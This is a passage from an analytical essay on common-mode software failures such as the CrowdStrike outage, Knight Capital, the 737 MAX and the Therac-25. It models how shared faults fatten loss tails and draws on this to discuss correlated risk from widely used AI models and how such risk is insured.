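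The recall covered about 6,000 aircraft, more than half of the A320 family in service. By December 1, fewer than 100 still needed the fix, according to *Airbus Recalls 6,000 A320 Jets* (Secard, 2025). JetBlue canceled about 20 flights. A bulletin from the law firm Clyde & Co, *Airbus safety issues demonstrate airlines resilience to minimise disruption* (2025), puts the injuries on the October flight at 15 and describes only minor delays at British carriers.

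The recall fits this record of software faults only if Airbus was right about the cause. On most aircraft, technicians fixed the problem by restoring an earlier software version that didn't have the fault. But EASA called the computer's malfunction only a "possible contributing factor", and according to Secard, unnamed sources told Reuters that the link to the JetBlue flight was unproven.

The trigger may also have been less local than a broken sensor, since many aircraft are exposed to a solar flare at the same time. Which computers it upset would still be a matter of chance, but several might have failed within hours of each other, and regulators would have had much less time to respond than they had with the MAX crashes.

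### What made the difference

| | Therac-25 | 737 MAX | A320 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units with the fault | 11 | 387 | About 6,000 |
| Known harmful events before the stop | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| First event to fleet-wide stop | 20 months | 4.5 months | 29 days |
| Deaths | 3 | 346 | 0 |
| Time out of normal use | About 6 months | 20 months | Hours, for most aircraft |

The low cost of stopping is probably the main explanation for the A320. FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) estimates that about 550 US aircraft might need the change, at three hours and $255 of labor each, or $140,250 in total, not counting parts. Boeing had no earlier version of MCAS to go back to, so a grounded MAX fleet would have had to stay grounded until the company redesigned the system. In November 2018 a Boeing official told American Airlines pilots that this might take six weeks. If the FAA believed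 such predictions, it had a reason to wait, because it would have expected the danger to end soon.

Cost explains the delay with the Therac-25 less well. It took ten months to discover that there was a software fault at all. AECL then told hospitals, within four days of the second Tyler overdose, to disable a key, which took some tape. Stopping the machines altogether was harder because they were also treating people with cancer, and Leveson and Turner say that science and engineering alone cannot settle when a regulator should forbid such a device.

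In the two deadly cases, people also had other explanations. Hospitals and AECL considered a bad switch, an electrical fault and a heating pad. After the Lion Air crash, FAA officials put much of the blame on the pilots. The A320's autopilot stayed on throughout the drop, so the crew would have been hard to blame. The aircraft also landed, so investigators had a working machine and a crew to interview.

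Regulators also differed in how much proof they wanted. EASA grounded thousands of A320s over a possible contributing factor. The FAA copied the order without the usual period for public comment, although in March 2019 it had kept the MAX flying because it lacked data. The inspector general later recommended that the FAA document how it makes grounding decisions and revise its method for estimating crash risk, and HSToday reports that the FAA agreed. The FAA may have learned from the MAX, but the A320 is a poor test of that because regulators can act on weak evidence more readily when the fix is easy.

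A more recent dispute suggests that it may not have changed much. In 2023, a device meant to protect the 737 MAX's engines in an emergency twice filled part of an aircraft with smoke. AviationPros' *Government Watchdog Urges FAA to Address Boeing Max Engine Issue* reports that one FAA team wanted all MAX operators to change their takeoff procedures until a permanent fix was ready. Others at the FAA disagreed, and the inspector general has since urged the agency to do more. The device isn't software, but its design is the same on every aircraft that has it, and its failures raise the same question of whether to act after one or two events.

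A delayed response allows more accidents when the fleet is larger. At one crash per 220 aircraft-years, the fleet of 387 MAX aircraft would have had a crash about every seven months, and the planned fleet of 4,800 about every 17 days. At the larger fleet's rate, about eight more crashes would have occurred in the 135 days between the Lion Air crash and the grounding, although regulators would surely have acted sooner. An AI model running in millions of copies would fail even more often if each copy failed at the same rate.

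### One event or several

A table of accident severity can list the MAX crashes as two entries, of 189 and 157 deaths, or as one entry of 346 for the fault they shared. The choice would have mattered far more if the FAA's December forecast had come true, because the table would then contain either 15 crashes with about 190 deaths each or a single entry of 2,900. A crash can kill only the people aboard and a few on the ground, but a fault can keep causing deaths for as long as the fleet keeps flying.

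Counting by fault makes sense if the aim is to learn how much harm one mistake can do. A workable method is to apply the repair test for common-mode failures, which combines accidents that one repair would have prevented. Redesigning MCAS would have prevented both crashes, so they count as one entry.

The Therac-25 is harder to count. Leveson and Turner linked the two Tyler overdoses to one coding error and the second Yakima overdose to another. The causes of the other three remain uncertain, although an FDA official thought the Hamilton overdose was probably another case of the Yakima error. Counting by coding error therefore gives at least two entries and requires guessing where the uncertain cases belong. But AECL eventually added a hardware circuit that shut off the beam after one dangerous pulse, whatever the software was doing. Such a circuit would probably have prevented all six massive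 overdoses, which is a good reason to count them as one entry with three deaths.

Counting by fault also changes the shape of the severity tail. Suppose that after each accident there is a probability q that people recognize the fault and stop the fleet. The probability that a fault causes more than k accidents is then

$$P(K > k) = (1-q)^k$$

With q at one half, only about one fault in 1,000 would cause more than ten accidents, and the tail would be thin. But q surely varies from fault to fault. If it is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, the average over all faults is

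$$P(K > k) = \int_0^1 (1-q)^k\,dq = \frac{1}{k+1}$$

One fault in 11 would now cause more than ten accidents. For large k, the distribution of accidents per fault is close to a power law with a tail index of 1, even if every accident does the same modest amount of harm. The even spread of q is an assumption, and three cases are too few to test it. But it shows how a heavy tail could arise from a minority of faults that people are very slow to recognize or act on.

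Nuclear accidents would have to be combined in the same way before the two records could be compared. Wheatley and colleagues assume that nuclear accidents are independent, but two accidents that one design change would have prevented should count as one entry. If only the software accidents were combined, their tail could look heavier just because they were counted differently.

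## Software faults that do their damage within minutes

Regulators had 132 days after the first 737 MAX crash to ground the fleet before the second. CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty update of July 19, 2024 after 78 minutes, but about 8.5 million computers still crashed. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital took 45 minutes to stop a fault that cost it more than $460 million. Both companies reacted far faster than anyone did with the Therac-25, but too slowly to prevent these losses.

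### How the CrowdStrike update crashed Windows

CrowdStrike sells Falcon, security software that large organizations install on their computers to detect attacks. The part on each computer, which the company calls a sensor, includes a driver that runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system. From there it can see what other programs do, and intruders have trouble switching it off. But a serious error in the driver crashes the whole computer. Microsoft's *Windows Security best practices for integrating and managing security tools* (2024) explains that kernel code cannot fail and restart as an ordinary program can.

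CrowdStrike updated the sensor in two ways. It released new code in stages, first on its own machines, then to early adopters and then to everyone, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. Between code releases, it sent out files of settings that specified which suspicious behavior the existing code should look for, and customers could not delay these files. Adam Meyers, a senior vice president at CrowdStrike, told a U.S. House hearing that the company released 10 to 12 of them a day, and that they went "to all customers in one session". CrowdStrike hurried because customers have no protection against the latest attacks until they receive the latest file.

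CrowdStrike introduced the fault on February 28, 2024, when it released version 7.11 of the sensor to all customers. The release included a new template for detecting attacks that misuse named pipes, which Windows programs use to pass data to each other. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the outage to this template, whose definition listed 21 input fields although the sensor's code supplied only 20 values.

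The miscount did no harm for nearly five months. CrowdStrike's staff wrote detection rules by filling in the template, and in the early rules they put a wildcard, which accepts any value, in the 21st field. The software therefore never tried to look up the 21st value and did not run into the fact that it had only 20. The company's automated tests used a fixed set of 12 cases, and every rule in them also had a wildcard in that field, so the tests did not expose the error.

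The crash then happened in five steps.

1. CrowdStrike wrote two new rules, one of which required a specific value in the 21st field.
2. A checking program, the Content Validator, compared the rules with the template's definition. The definition listed 21 fields, so the rule passed.
3. At 04:09 UTC on July 19, CrowdStrike released the rules to Windows computers in a file numbered 291.
4. The next time Windows notified a sensor about a named pipe, the sensor went to the 21st place in a list of 20. It treated whatever lay just past the end of the list as a memory address.
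5. The code checked that this address was not empty. It was not empty, but it did not lead to usable memory either, and the attempt to read from it crashed Windows.

Microsoft examined crash reports from affected computers and found the same error.

The validator could not catch the mistake because it compared the new rule with the faulty definition. Ariane 5's backup guidance unit had a similar weakness.

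CrowdStrike withdrew the file at 05:27 UTC, which prevented new crashes but did not fix the computers that had already crashed. The sensor had saved the file to disk, and its driver loads early in startup, so restarting a computer could crash it again. Technicians at first had to repair machines by hand, and the recovery took days.

### Why so many computers failed together

The outage began when a new rule made the sensor look up the 21st value, which triggered the shared fault. Windows computers with version 7.11 or later had carried that fault for up to 142 days. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) lists four earlier rules for the same template, one released on March 5 and three in April, and all of them worked as expected. Those rules were also delivered simultaneously, but none made the sensor look up the 21st value.

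The July file supplied that trigger, and a crash then required only a named-pipe event, which is routine in Windows. The Tyler overdoses required an operator to correct a typing error within eight seconds, whereas here a computer only had to be switched on and connected.

CrowdStrike then sent the file containing the bad rule to everyone at once, which made the failure fleet-wide. If it had first sent the file to a thousand computers and waited an hour, those thousand would have crashed and the company would presumably have stopped there. It has since begun releasing such files in stages.

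The computers that did not crash help confirm this explanation. A Windows machine that was offline from 04:09 to 05:27 had the fault but never received the trigger, and it worked normally when it reconnected. Sensors older than version 7.11 did not have the template. Linux and macOS computers were unaffected because Falcon does not use file 291 on those systems, according to CrowdStrike's *Technical Details* (2024). The file contains rules about named pipes on Windows.

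Linux and macOS machines were unaffected because this fault was in a template for Windows. CrowdStrike sent updates to Linux and macOS users too, and a similar miscount in a Linux template could have caused trouble there. The company later checked its other templates on every platform and found no others with the wrong number of inputs.

An average of about 109,000 computers crashed per minute over the 78 minutes, so even a quick reaction would have left many down. If computers had picked up the file at a steady pace, withdrawing it after ten minutes would still have left about 1.1 million down. The true number would probably have been higher, because computers that were already online likely received the file early.

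Meyers testified that CrowdStrike had gone a decade without such an incident before the outage. At 10 to 12 files a day, that would be about 40,000 releases, although the company may not have kept up that pace throughout. The outage crashed 8.5 million machines, which averages out to roughly 200 per release. If every release had crashed about 200 machines, the average harm would have been the same, but customers would have complained on the first day and CrowdStrike would have changed its process. Because the harm came all at once, the company had a decade of reassuring experience and no small failures to learn from.

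### How far the outage spread

Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the outage affected 8.5 million machines, less than one percent of all Windows machines. Microsoft received fewer crash reports than that because it collects only a sample, and only from customers who agree to send them.

The CrowdStrike outage caused much more disruption than crashing a random one percent of the world's Windows computers would have, because the crashes were concentrated in organizations that many people depend on. CrowdStrike's customers included 298 of the 500 largest American companies and 43 of the 50 US states. Airlines canceled 3,000 flights and delayed 11,800 more, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Grill CrowdStrike on IT Outage and Cybersecurity Gaps*, and the outage also disrupted surgeries and emergency call centers.

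The outage was therefore a common-mode failure followed by many cascades. One correction to the template would have prevented all 8.5 million computer crashes. The canceled flights were part of a cascade, because the aircraft themselves did not have the fault. A count of crashed computers measures only the common-mode failure and omits the harm that cascades caused to people who didn't use Falcon.

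### Knight Capital

Knight Capital was an American stock trading firm that accounted for about 10 percent of trading in US-listed shares. The main account of its failure is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator. Knight settled without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent those to exchanges. Knight stopped using one of the router's features, Power Peg, in 2003 but left the code on its servers. Power Peg used a counter to stop once it had bought or sold enough shares. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked. After that, Power Peg would have kept sending orders indefinitely if anyone had switched it on.

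In July 2012 Knight was preparing for a New York Stock Exchange program due to start on August 1. Knight's programmers wrote new code to replace Power Peg, and they reused the flag, or software switch, that had once turned Power Peg on. This was safe as long as the old code was gone. A technician missed one of the router's eight servers when copying the new code to them, and Knight did not have a second person check the work.

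Knight had installed the code in stages, on a few servers at a time over several days starting on July 27. The fault did not appear during those days, presumably because the exchange's program had not begun and no customer had yet sent an order with the reused flag. A gradual release reveals a fault only if the trigger can occur during the early stages.

From about 8:01 a.m. on August 1, one of Knight's systems sent staff 97 automatic emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Nobody acted on these warnings, because Knight had not designed the emails as alerts and its staff did not usually read them as they came in. The market opened at 9:30, so the staff had almost an hour and a half to find the problem, about twice as long as the disaster lasted.

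When trading began, seven servers handled the new orders correctly, but the eighth activated Power Peg. For each of the 212 customer orders it processed, it kept sending out new orders even after it had bought or sold enough. In about 45 minutes, Knight made 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and owed another $3.15 billion of shares it had sold without owning them.

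Knight's staff then made the problem worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working, because they guessed that it was to blame. Those servers still had Power Peg, so they began to malfunction in the same way as the eighth. Airbus fixed most of its A320s by going back to an earlier version of the software, but at Knight the earlier version contained the fault.

### Why nobody at Knight stopped it in time

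Knight's total loss is the average loss per trade, h, multiplied by the number of trades per second, r, and the number of seconds before someone stopped the router, T:

$$H = h\,r\,T \approx \$115 \times 1{,}480 \times 2{,}700 \approx \$460\text{ million}$$

A large firm can easily absorb a $115 loss on one trade. The losses became disastrous because the firm made nearly 1,500 such trades every second. One faulty server was enough at first, because it could repeat its mistake more times in a second than 1,000 elevators would fail in a century if each failed once every 500 years.

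Senior staff noticed the unwanted shares piling up in an internal account soon after the market opened. The account had a limit of $2 million, which Knight would have passed in about one second at that morning's average pace. But the limit was not connected to anything that could stop orders. Knight's monitoring screen did not display limits or sound alarms, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. The account also held shares from several other sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the new ones came from.

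Knight had no written procedure for deciding when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market, and its technicians tried to diagnose the fault while the router was still trading. Stopping the router first would have cost much less. Knight lost an average of about $10 million a minute, so a halt after one minute would have cost a little more than the $7.5 million it had lost the previous October, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data in the live market. Knight had responded to that earlier loss by fixing the particular problem that caused it.

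An automatic limit could have reacted in time. One of Knight's trading groups already had a limit that stopped trading in some strategies when losses became too large, but the router had nothing comparable. The SEC also faulted the firm for not comparing the orders leaving the router with the orders entering it, which would have exposed thousands of trades for a single customer order almost at once.

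Knight is a poor example of a fleet-wide failure. The fault was in one firm's servers, and it began on one of them. Other traders were affected because prices moved by more than 10 percent in 37 stocks where Knight was doing over half the trading, but some of them got better prices than they would have otherwise. Much of the $460 million Knight lost presumably went to the firms and people it traded with, whereas the money spent on Ariane 5 was lost when the rocket exploded.

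The failure at Knight is a much better example of software doing harm faster than people can respond. Staff saw within minutes, rather than after months of accident reports, that something was wrong, but each further minute cost millions.

### The five famous cases compared

*Software is Infrastructure* (Bernardi, Francalanza and colleagues, 2025) lists the human harm and financial cost of 16 well-known software failures, including all five in the table below. The cost figures for Ariane 5 and the 737 MAX come from that paper and are not adjusted for inflation. Boeing's 2020 estimate for the 737 MAX was slightly lower, at $18.4 billion.

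Sources disagree on two entries, the Therac-25 deaths and the CrowdStrike losses. Bernardi and colleagues give six deaths for the Therac-25, but Leveson and Turner attribute only three to the overdoses and report that the first Yakima patient was still alive years later. For CrowdStrike, *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) cites losses of $5.4 billion for Fortune 500 companies alone and worldwide estimates of up to $10 billion. Trout and colleagues give a much higher figure of tens of billions of dollars in the United States.

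| | Therac-25 | Ariane 5 Flight 501 | Knight Capital | 737 MAX | CrowdStrike |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units with the fault | 11 machines | 2 guidance units on the rocket | 1 server, later 8 | 387 aircraft | At least 8.5 million computers |
| Units that failed | 4 machines, in 6 overdoses | 2 | 1, later up to 8 | 2 | About 8.5 million |
| Time over which they failed | 19 months | 0.05 seconds | 45 minutes | 132 days | About 78 minutes |
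| Deaths | 3 | 0 | 0 | 346 | None recorded |
| Money lost | Unknown | $370 million | $460 million | About $20 billion | $5.4 billion to $10 billion |
| What stopped the harm | A halt to routine treatment, then a hardware shut-off | Nothing (the rocket was lost) | Staff stopped the orders | Worldwide grounding | Withdrawal of the file, then repair of each computer |

Of the five cases, only CrowdStrike is a good example of one fault hitting many separate systems at once. Ariane 5's two guidance units were in the same rocket, and the Therac-25 and the 737 MAX failed one machine at a time. A forecaster can therefore cite CrowdStrike as evidence that copies of a program fail together, but the other four cases support different claims.

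The longer list in Bernardi and colleagues adds no other clear accident of this kind. It includes malicious software that spread through a shared flaw in Windows, but attackers caused that harm on purpose. The list is weak evidence of how common such accidents are, because Bernardi and colleagues chose cases that would interest their students and had well-documented costs.

A faulty update from the security company Symantec also crashed Windows computers in 2007, as Representative Eric Swalwell pointed out at the U.S. House hearing. Symantec responded by releasing updates gradually and moving code out of the kernel. CrowdStrike was still sending its settings files to all its customers at once 17 years later, so companies evidently learn little from their competitors' failures.

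Google Cloud had a similar outage in June 2025, though it did not involve customers' own computers. According to *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026), a program that authorizes every request to Google Cloud tried to use an empty memory address. The failure spread through a database that Google copies around the world and disrupted more than 70 services in over 40 regions for seven hours. The worldwide copying apparently exposed every region to the same problem, much as CrowdStrike's update system had exposed its customers a year earlier.

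After the original error stopped Google's servers, they all restarted at once and flooded the regional databases with requests, which prolonged the outage by hours. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* treats this flood as the root cause. The flood explains much of the outage's length, but the servers would not have restarted without the original error.

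## Whether failing together makes the severity tail heavier

The third premise of the case for using the software record is that AI accidents have a heavier severity tail than accidents at independent plants because AI systems fail together. This is at least partly right, as a hypothetical example shows.

A company runs 1,000 sites. Each has a 1 percent chance per year of a failure that costs $1 million, and the sites fail independently. On average ten fail, so an average year costs $10 million. The standard deviation, which measures how far a typical year strays from that average, is (in millions of dollars)

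$$\sqrt{1000 \times 0.01 \times 0.99} \approx 3.15$$

Now suppose that a tenth of each site's risk comes from a shock that hits every site, such as a bad software update. The shock has a 0.1 percent chance of happening in any year, and each site also has a chance of about 0.9 percent of failing by itself. This is the beta-factor model with a β of 0.1. No single site is any riskier than before, so the average year still costs $10 million. But a year with the shock costs $1 billion, and the standard deviation is ten times as large:

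$$\sqrt{0.001 \times (1000 - 9)^2 + 9} \approx 31.5$$

The first term under the root comes from the shock, and the 9 comes from all the ordinary failures.

| Cost of one year | Independent sites | Sites with the shared shock |
|---|---|---|
| At least $15 million | 8% | 4% |
| At least $30 million | 1 in 5 million | 1 in 1,000 |
| $1 billion | 1 in 10²⁰⁰⁰ | 1 in 1,000 |

The shock moves losses into the tail without raising the average. It halves the chance of a moderately bad year, because it moves a tenth of the risk from ordinary years into one year in a thousand. The company has a 90 percent chance of going a century without a shock, in which case its record over that century would probably look slightly better than that of a competitor with independent sites.

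A shared fault makes the worst case much larger, but a heavy tail in the power-law sense also requires losses of many different sizes. Here, almost no year has losses of $100 million or $500 million, and none has losses above $1 billion, so the tail is not yet heavy in that sense.

### What counts as one event

If each site's failure counts as one event, every event in the example costs $1 million, with or without the shock. If each cause counts as one event, every event still costs $1 million when the sites fail independently, but with the shock about one in 9,000 costs $1 billion. Failing together therefore makes the severity tail heavier in this example only if we count causes. Forecasters should count causes here, for the same reason that the two 737 MAX crashes count as one entry. The shock makes no difference to someone who lives next to one of the sites, because that site's risk is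 1 percent either way.

The nuclear record has the same problem. Visualizing Energy's *What do these charts say about the safety of nuclear reactors?* counts ten accidents that damaged a reactor core in more than 19,000 reactor-years, or about one per 1,900. It counts the three cores that melted at Fukushima as one accident. Counting them separately would raise the total to 12, or one per 1,600 reactor-years, a small change in frequency.

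The change in severity is much larger. Counting by cause makes Fukushima a single entry, because one tsunami flooded the plant. That entry accounts for about 60 percent of all recorded nuclear damage, and *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails* (2015) converts that share into a tail index of 0.4. If the damage were split equally among the three reactors, each would account for 20 percent, and the same rule would give an index of up to 0.8, depending on the size of the next-largest accident.

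Insurers have to settle the question in their contracts. In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that a hurricane has a name and a measurable strength, while a change that makes an AI model invent facts in response to certain prompts has neither, even if it harms every company that uses the model. They give this as a reason nobody sells catastrophe bonds for AI. Such a bond pays out when a measurable trigger occurs, and triggers such as a provider's outage or its return to an older model may not match the insured companies' losses.

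### Heavy tails at independent plants

Every failure in the example caused the same loss. Losses from real accidents vary, and differences between sites can produce a power law in losses even if nothing makes the sites fail together.

Suppose that accident costs at any one site follow an exponential curve, which has a thin tail. The chance that an accident there costs more than x is e^(−rx), and the site's average accident costs 1/r. A plant beside a large city would have a small r and a high average cost. If r itself varies between sites according to an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, averaging over all the sites gives

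$$P(X > x) = \int_0^\infty e^{-rx}\, e^{-r}\, dr = \frac{1}{1+x}$$

For large x, this is a power law with a tail index of 1. About one accident in 100 costs more than 100 units, compared with about one in 10⁴³ if every site had an r of exactly 1.

Powers and Xu (2025), in *Assessing Risk Heterogeneity through Heavy-Tailed Frequency and Severity Mixtures*, prove that mixing exponentially distributed losses produces a power-law tail only if their averages are themselves spread about as widely as a power law. If the worst site's average loss were only ten times the typical site's, the tail would eventually become thin. *Heavy-Tailed Loss Frequencies from Mixtures of Negative Binomial and Poisson Counts* (2022) argues that heavy-tailed models in insurance more often describe differences between customers with mundane risks than violent physical events.

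Reactors may well differ enough to produce a heavy tail without any connection between plants. According to *Multiple Outlier Detection*, whether a large release of radiation becomes a financial disaster depends partly on where it happens. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* models an accident as a cascade inside one plant, which can also produce a heavy tail without connected plants. It divides the nuclear record into five successive periods and finds a tail index of about 0.7 in all of them, so AI accidents would need an unusually heavy tail to exceed the nuclear one.

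### When sharing makes huge losses rarer

If single accidents already have a very heavy tail, failing together can make an enormous total loss less likely. The algebra is short. Suppose that each of N sites suffers one loss, drawn from a power law that starts at 1 and has a tail index of a. If the losses are independent, a very large total almost always comes from one huge loss, and there are N chances of getting one:

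$$P(\text{total} > x) \approx N x^{-a}$$

If the sites share everything, they all suffer the same loss, and the total is N times a single draw:

$$P(\text{total} > x) = (x/N)^{-a} = N^a x^{-a}$$

Dividing the second result by the first gives N^(a−1). With 1,000 sites and a tail index of 2, sharing makes a huge total 1,000 times as likely. With an index of 0.55, the estimate for nuclear accidents, sharing makes it about 1/22 as likely. At an index of 1, sharing makes no difference.

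A thousand independent plants have a thousand chances of a disaster on the scale of Fukushima. If the plants share every failure, there is only one chance, of a loss 1,000 times as large. At a tail index of 0.55, multiplying the loss by 1,000 makes it only about 45 times as likely to pass a given large total. That doesn't make up for having one chance instead of a thousand, so complete sharing makes passing that total less likely.

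*Infinite-mean models in risk management* (Chen and Wang, 2024) describes the same reversal for some kinds of dependence weaker than complete sharing. Stronger dependence enlarges the tail of the total if single losses have a finite mean, and shrinks it if the mean is infinite. Insurers pool risks because averaging many independent losses from a bell curve reduces the spread. But *Aggregate Cyber-Risk Management in the IoT Age* (Pal, Huang and colleagues, 2021) shows that for losses from a Lévy distribution, which has a tail index of 0.5 and so an infinite mean, the average of n independent losses is n times as spread out as a single loss.

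The third premise assumes that independence protects the plants, which is true for small and moderate losses but not for losses like those in the nuclear record. Sharing is most dangerous where each failure does a little harm that could never become a catastrophe by itself. In the CrowdStrike outage, for example, a worldwide cost of $10 billion would come to about $1,200 per crashed computer.

Software losses in general are harder to classify. Chen and Wang cite studies that put the tail index for cyber losses at 0.6 to 0.7, which implies an infinite mean. *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk* (Dacorogna, Debbabi and Kratz, 2022) found a heavy tail but a finite mean in complaints to the French Gendarmerie. Those complaints concern crimes, so they are weak evidence about accidents.

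### Where the tail stops

A fleet has a finite number of units, which limits the damage a shared fault can do. Either company's 1,000 sites can lose at most $1 billion in a year. The company with the shared shock is more likely to reach any given total between about $22 million and that limit. The company with independent sites is more likely to reach smaller totals, down to the size of an ordinary year.

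The ceiling also limits the reversal for very heavy tails. A single plant can do only so much damage, because it has limited fuel and a limited number of people and buildings nearby. A total far above that limit requires several plants to fail badly in the same period, so sharing again makes such a total more likely.

The maximum possible loss from a failure in widely used software is high. CrowdStrike's update crashed less than 1 percent of Windows computers. Crashing all of them at $1,200 each would cost more than $1 trillion. This estimate is rough because the computers that crashed belonged to unusually important organizations, so crashing an average computer might cost less, but if every computer failed, there would also be far fewer working systems to fall back on.

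Leung and colleagues call the maximum loss from a failure in a widely used AI model "unbounded in the limit" because the number of businesses that depend on such models keeps growing, though the maximum is finite at any given time. A software seller can cap its own liability by contract. *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (2026) considers sellers that accept liability for what their AI does, and notes that one fault could bring claims on every contract at once, up to each contract's maximum payout. These caps protect the seller, but customers still bear any harm above them.

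A heavy tail still matters when the largest possible loss is finite but very large. With an index of 0.55, losses in each tenfold band add about 2.8 times as much to the average as those in the band below, because they are ten times as large but only about 3.5 times rarer. The largest possible losses therefore account for most of the average, and raising the maximum tenfold also multiplies the average by about 2.8. Chen and Wang defend models with an infinite mean on similar grounds, even though the world's money is finite. Such models often fit the data better, and cutting off the tail at a chosen point can give unstable or misleading answers.

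### Losses that follow the number of copies

Shared faults can produce a true power law if products differ enough in popularity. The installed base of a product is the number of copies in use. Suppose that installed bases follow a power law with index a, so the chance that a product has more than b copies is

$$P(B > b) = (b/b_0)^{-a}$$

where b₀ is the smallest installed base. Suppose also that a fault hits a fixed share s of the copies and costs c for each copy it hits. The loss is then L = scB, and it exceeds x exactly when B exceeds x/(sc):

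$$P(L > x) = P\!\left(B > \frac{x}{sc}\right) = \left(\frac{x}{s\,c\,b_0}\right)^{-a}$$

The losses have the same tail index as the installed bases. Halving the cost per copy or the share of copies hit would make every loss smaller but leave the index unchanged. The index for large losses also stays the same if s varies from fault to fault, as long as s doesn't depend on the product's size.

Chen and Wang report that firm sizes follow a power law with an index of about 1. If installed bases follow the same law, losses from shared faults would also have an index of about 1. That tail is heavy, but lighter than the one for nuclear accidents, which has an estimated index of 0.55. About 1 in 1,000 losses would exceed 1,000 times the smallest loss, compared with 22 in 1,000 at the nuclear index.

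The result depends on harm growing in proportion to the installed base. If harm instead grows as the base raised to the power k, the tail index is a/k. Cascades could push k above 1, because when everyone uses the same product nobody has a working alternative. Matching the nuclear index would require a k of about 1.8, so doubling the number of copies would multiply the harm by 3.5. k could also fall below 1 if companies with more customers limited each fault to a smaller share of them. If harm grew only as the square root of the base, for example, the index would be 2.

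The derivation also assumes that there are many products and that popular ones are as likely as obscure ones to have such a fault. If a few AI models served nearly everyone, a model-wide failure could have only a few possible sizes. The worst case could still be enormous, but five or six points would be too few for a meaningful power-law fit.

### How independent the plants are

Power plants share designs, suppliers and regulators, so they are not independent, unlike the sites in the example. They may have much less in common than copies of a program, but even a small shared risk can greatly increase the standard deviation. If only 1 percent of each site's risk in the example came from a shock common to all 1,000, the standard deviation would rise from $3.15 million to about $10 million.

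Wheatley and colleagues found that the distribution of damage changed soon after the accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979. If so, an accident at one plant seems to have altered later losses at others, presumably because operators and regulators elsewhere reacted to it. Losses at different plants are then unlikely to be fully independent. However, *Exploring the limits* found similar tails in all five of its periods, which is some evidence against a sudden change.

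Fukushima is a greater problem for the comparison. The largest accident in the nuclear record, it was a common-mode failure in which one tsunami disabled several reactors. The nuclear tail that AI accidents are supposed to exceed therefore already includes shared causes within a site, and the record cannot be used to estimate how heavy the tail would be if reactors never failed together.

### Models of a risk that more users cannot dilute

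Several recent papers apply the reasoning of the 1,000 sites to AI. Xu and colleagues consider an insurer with many customers who all use AI agents. In most periods, the customers' losses are independent. With probability q, a bad model update puts all of them into a worse state together. As the number of customers grows, the variance of the average loss per customer does not fall to zero but approaches

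$$q(1-q)\,(m_{\text{bad}} - m_{\text{normal}})^2$$

where the two m's are the average losses in the bad and normal states. For the sites above, this gives a standard deviation of about $31,000 per site, roughly three times the average loss, whether there are a thousand sites or a million. With a million independent sites it would be about $100. Xu and colleagues conclude that insurers need payout limits, exclusions, reinsurance or government support for this part of the risk.

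Two economists at the US Federal Reserve, Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, reach a similar result with a different measure, the average harm in the worst 5 percent of cases. In their illustration, ordinary harm averages 0.15 per agent, and a shock with a 3 percent chance adds 1 to the harm from each agent. Expected harm is 0.18. In the worst 5 percent of cases, average harm approaches

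$$\frac{0.03}{0.05} + 0.15 = 0.75$$

as the fleet grows, and adding more agents cannot reduce it further. Without the shock it would fall towards 0.15. If the agents also copy one another, the floor rises. When each agent passes on 60 percent of its peers' average behavior, the floor is 2.5 times as high.

Both results follow from assuming that one event reaches everyone. Economists have used the same mathematics for bank loans since at least the 1990s, because a recession hurts many borrowers at once. Nagaraj and Lee also assume that ordinary harms are independent and have a finite variance. This excludes losses like those from nuclear accidents, for which adding more independent sites would not help either. They chose their numbers for illustration and consider calibration largely unsolved, because a regulator may have only one fleet-wide event on record, or none.

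Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, measured the common part instead of assuming it. They gave seven language models 64 trading scenarios and removed the part of each decision that simply responded to the gap between a share's price and its true value. For N models, the variance of the average remainder is

$$\frac{(1-\rho)\,\sigma^2}{N} + \rho\,\sigma^2$$

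where σ² is the variance for a single model and ρ is the average correlation between models. The first term shrinks as N grows, and the second does not. The single-model variance was 0.021 and the floor was 0.010, so even an unlimited number of such models would remove only about half of it. This assumes that a straight line captures the sensible part of each decision and that additional models would resemble these seven.

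Correlated behavior sometimes helped in the simulated markets. When the AI traders had accurate information, prices stayed closer to true value as more of them took part. But when they all received the same false commentary, pricing errors at full AI participation reached five to seven times the baseline. A shared model can therefore spread a correct response as widely as a mistake. *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* (2026) points out that buying from several vendors does not protect an insurer from a defect in a model they all use, but one correction to that model can help every insurer that adopts it.

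How much this matters today depends on how likely the shock is and how many users it reaches. Trout and colleagues think the risk of many AI losses from one cause is currently low, or that insurers can manage it through exclusions, but they expect it to grow quickly as companies come to depend on a few providers. Leung and colleagues say it would count against their concern if a serious failure at a major provider caused widespread losses without much disruption to the insurance market.

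None of these models can supply the missing numbers. *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* suggests taking them from cloud outages, software supply-chain incidents and cases where a company had to withdraw a new version of an AI model. Most of those are software accidents. Because the models depend on the software record to estimate the size of the shared risk, they are not independent support for using that record.

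## Software monoculture and shared AI models

A monoculture exists when many users depend on the same software, model or supplier. The word comes from farming, where one disease can destroy a whole field planted with a single variety. It is hard to tell how much of a monoculture AI is. Counting each model's users isn't enough, because models from competing companies may make the same mistakes.

### From farming to Windows

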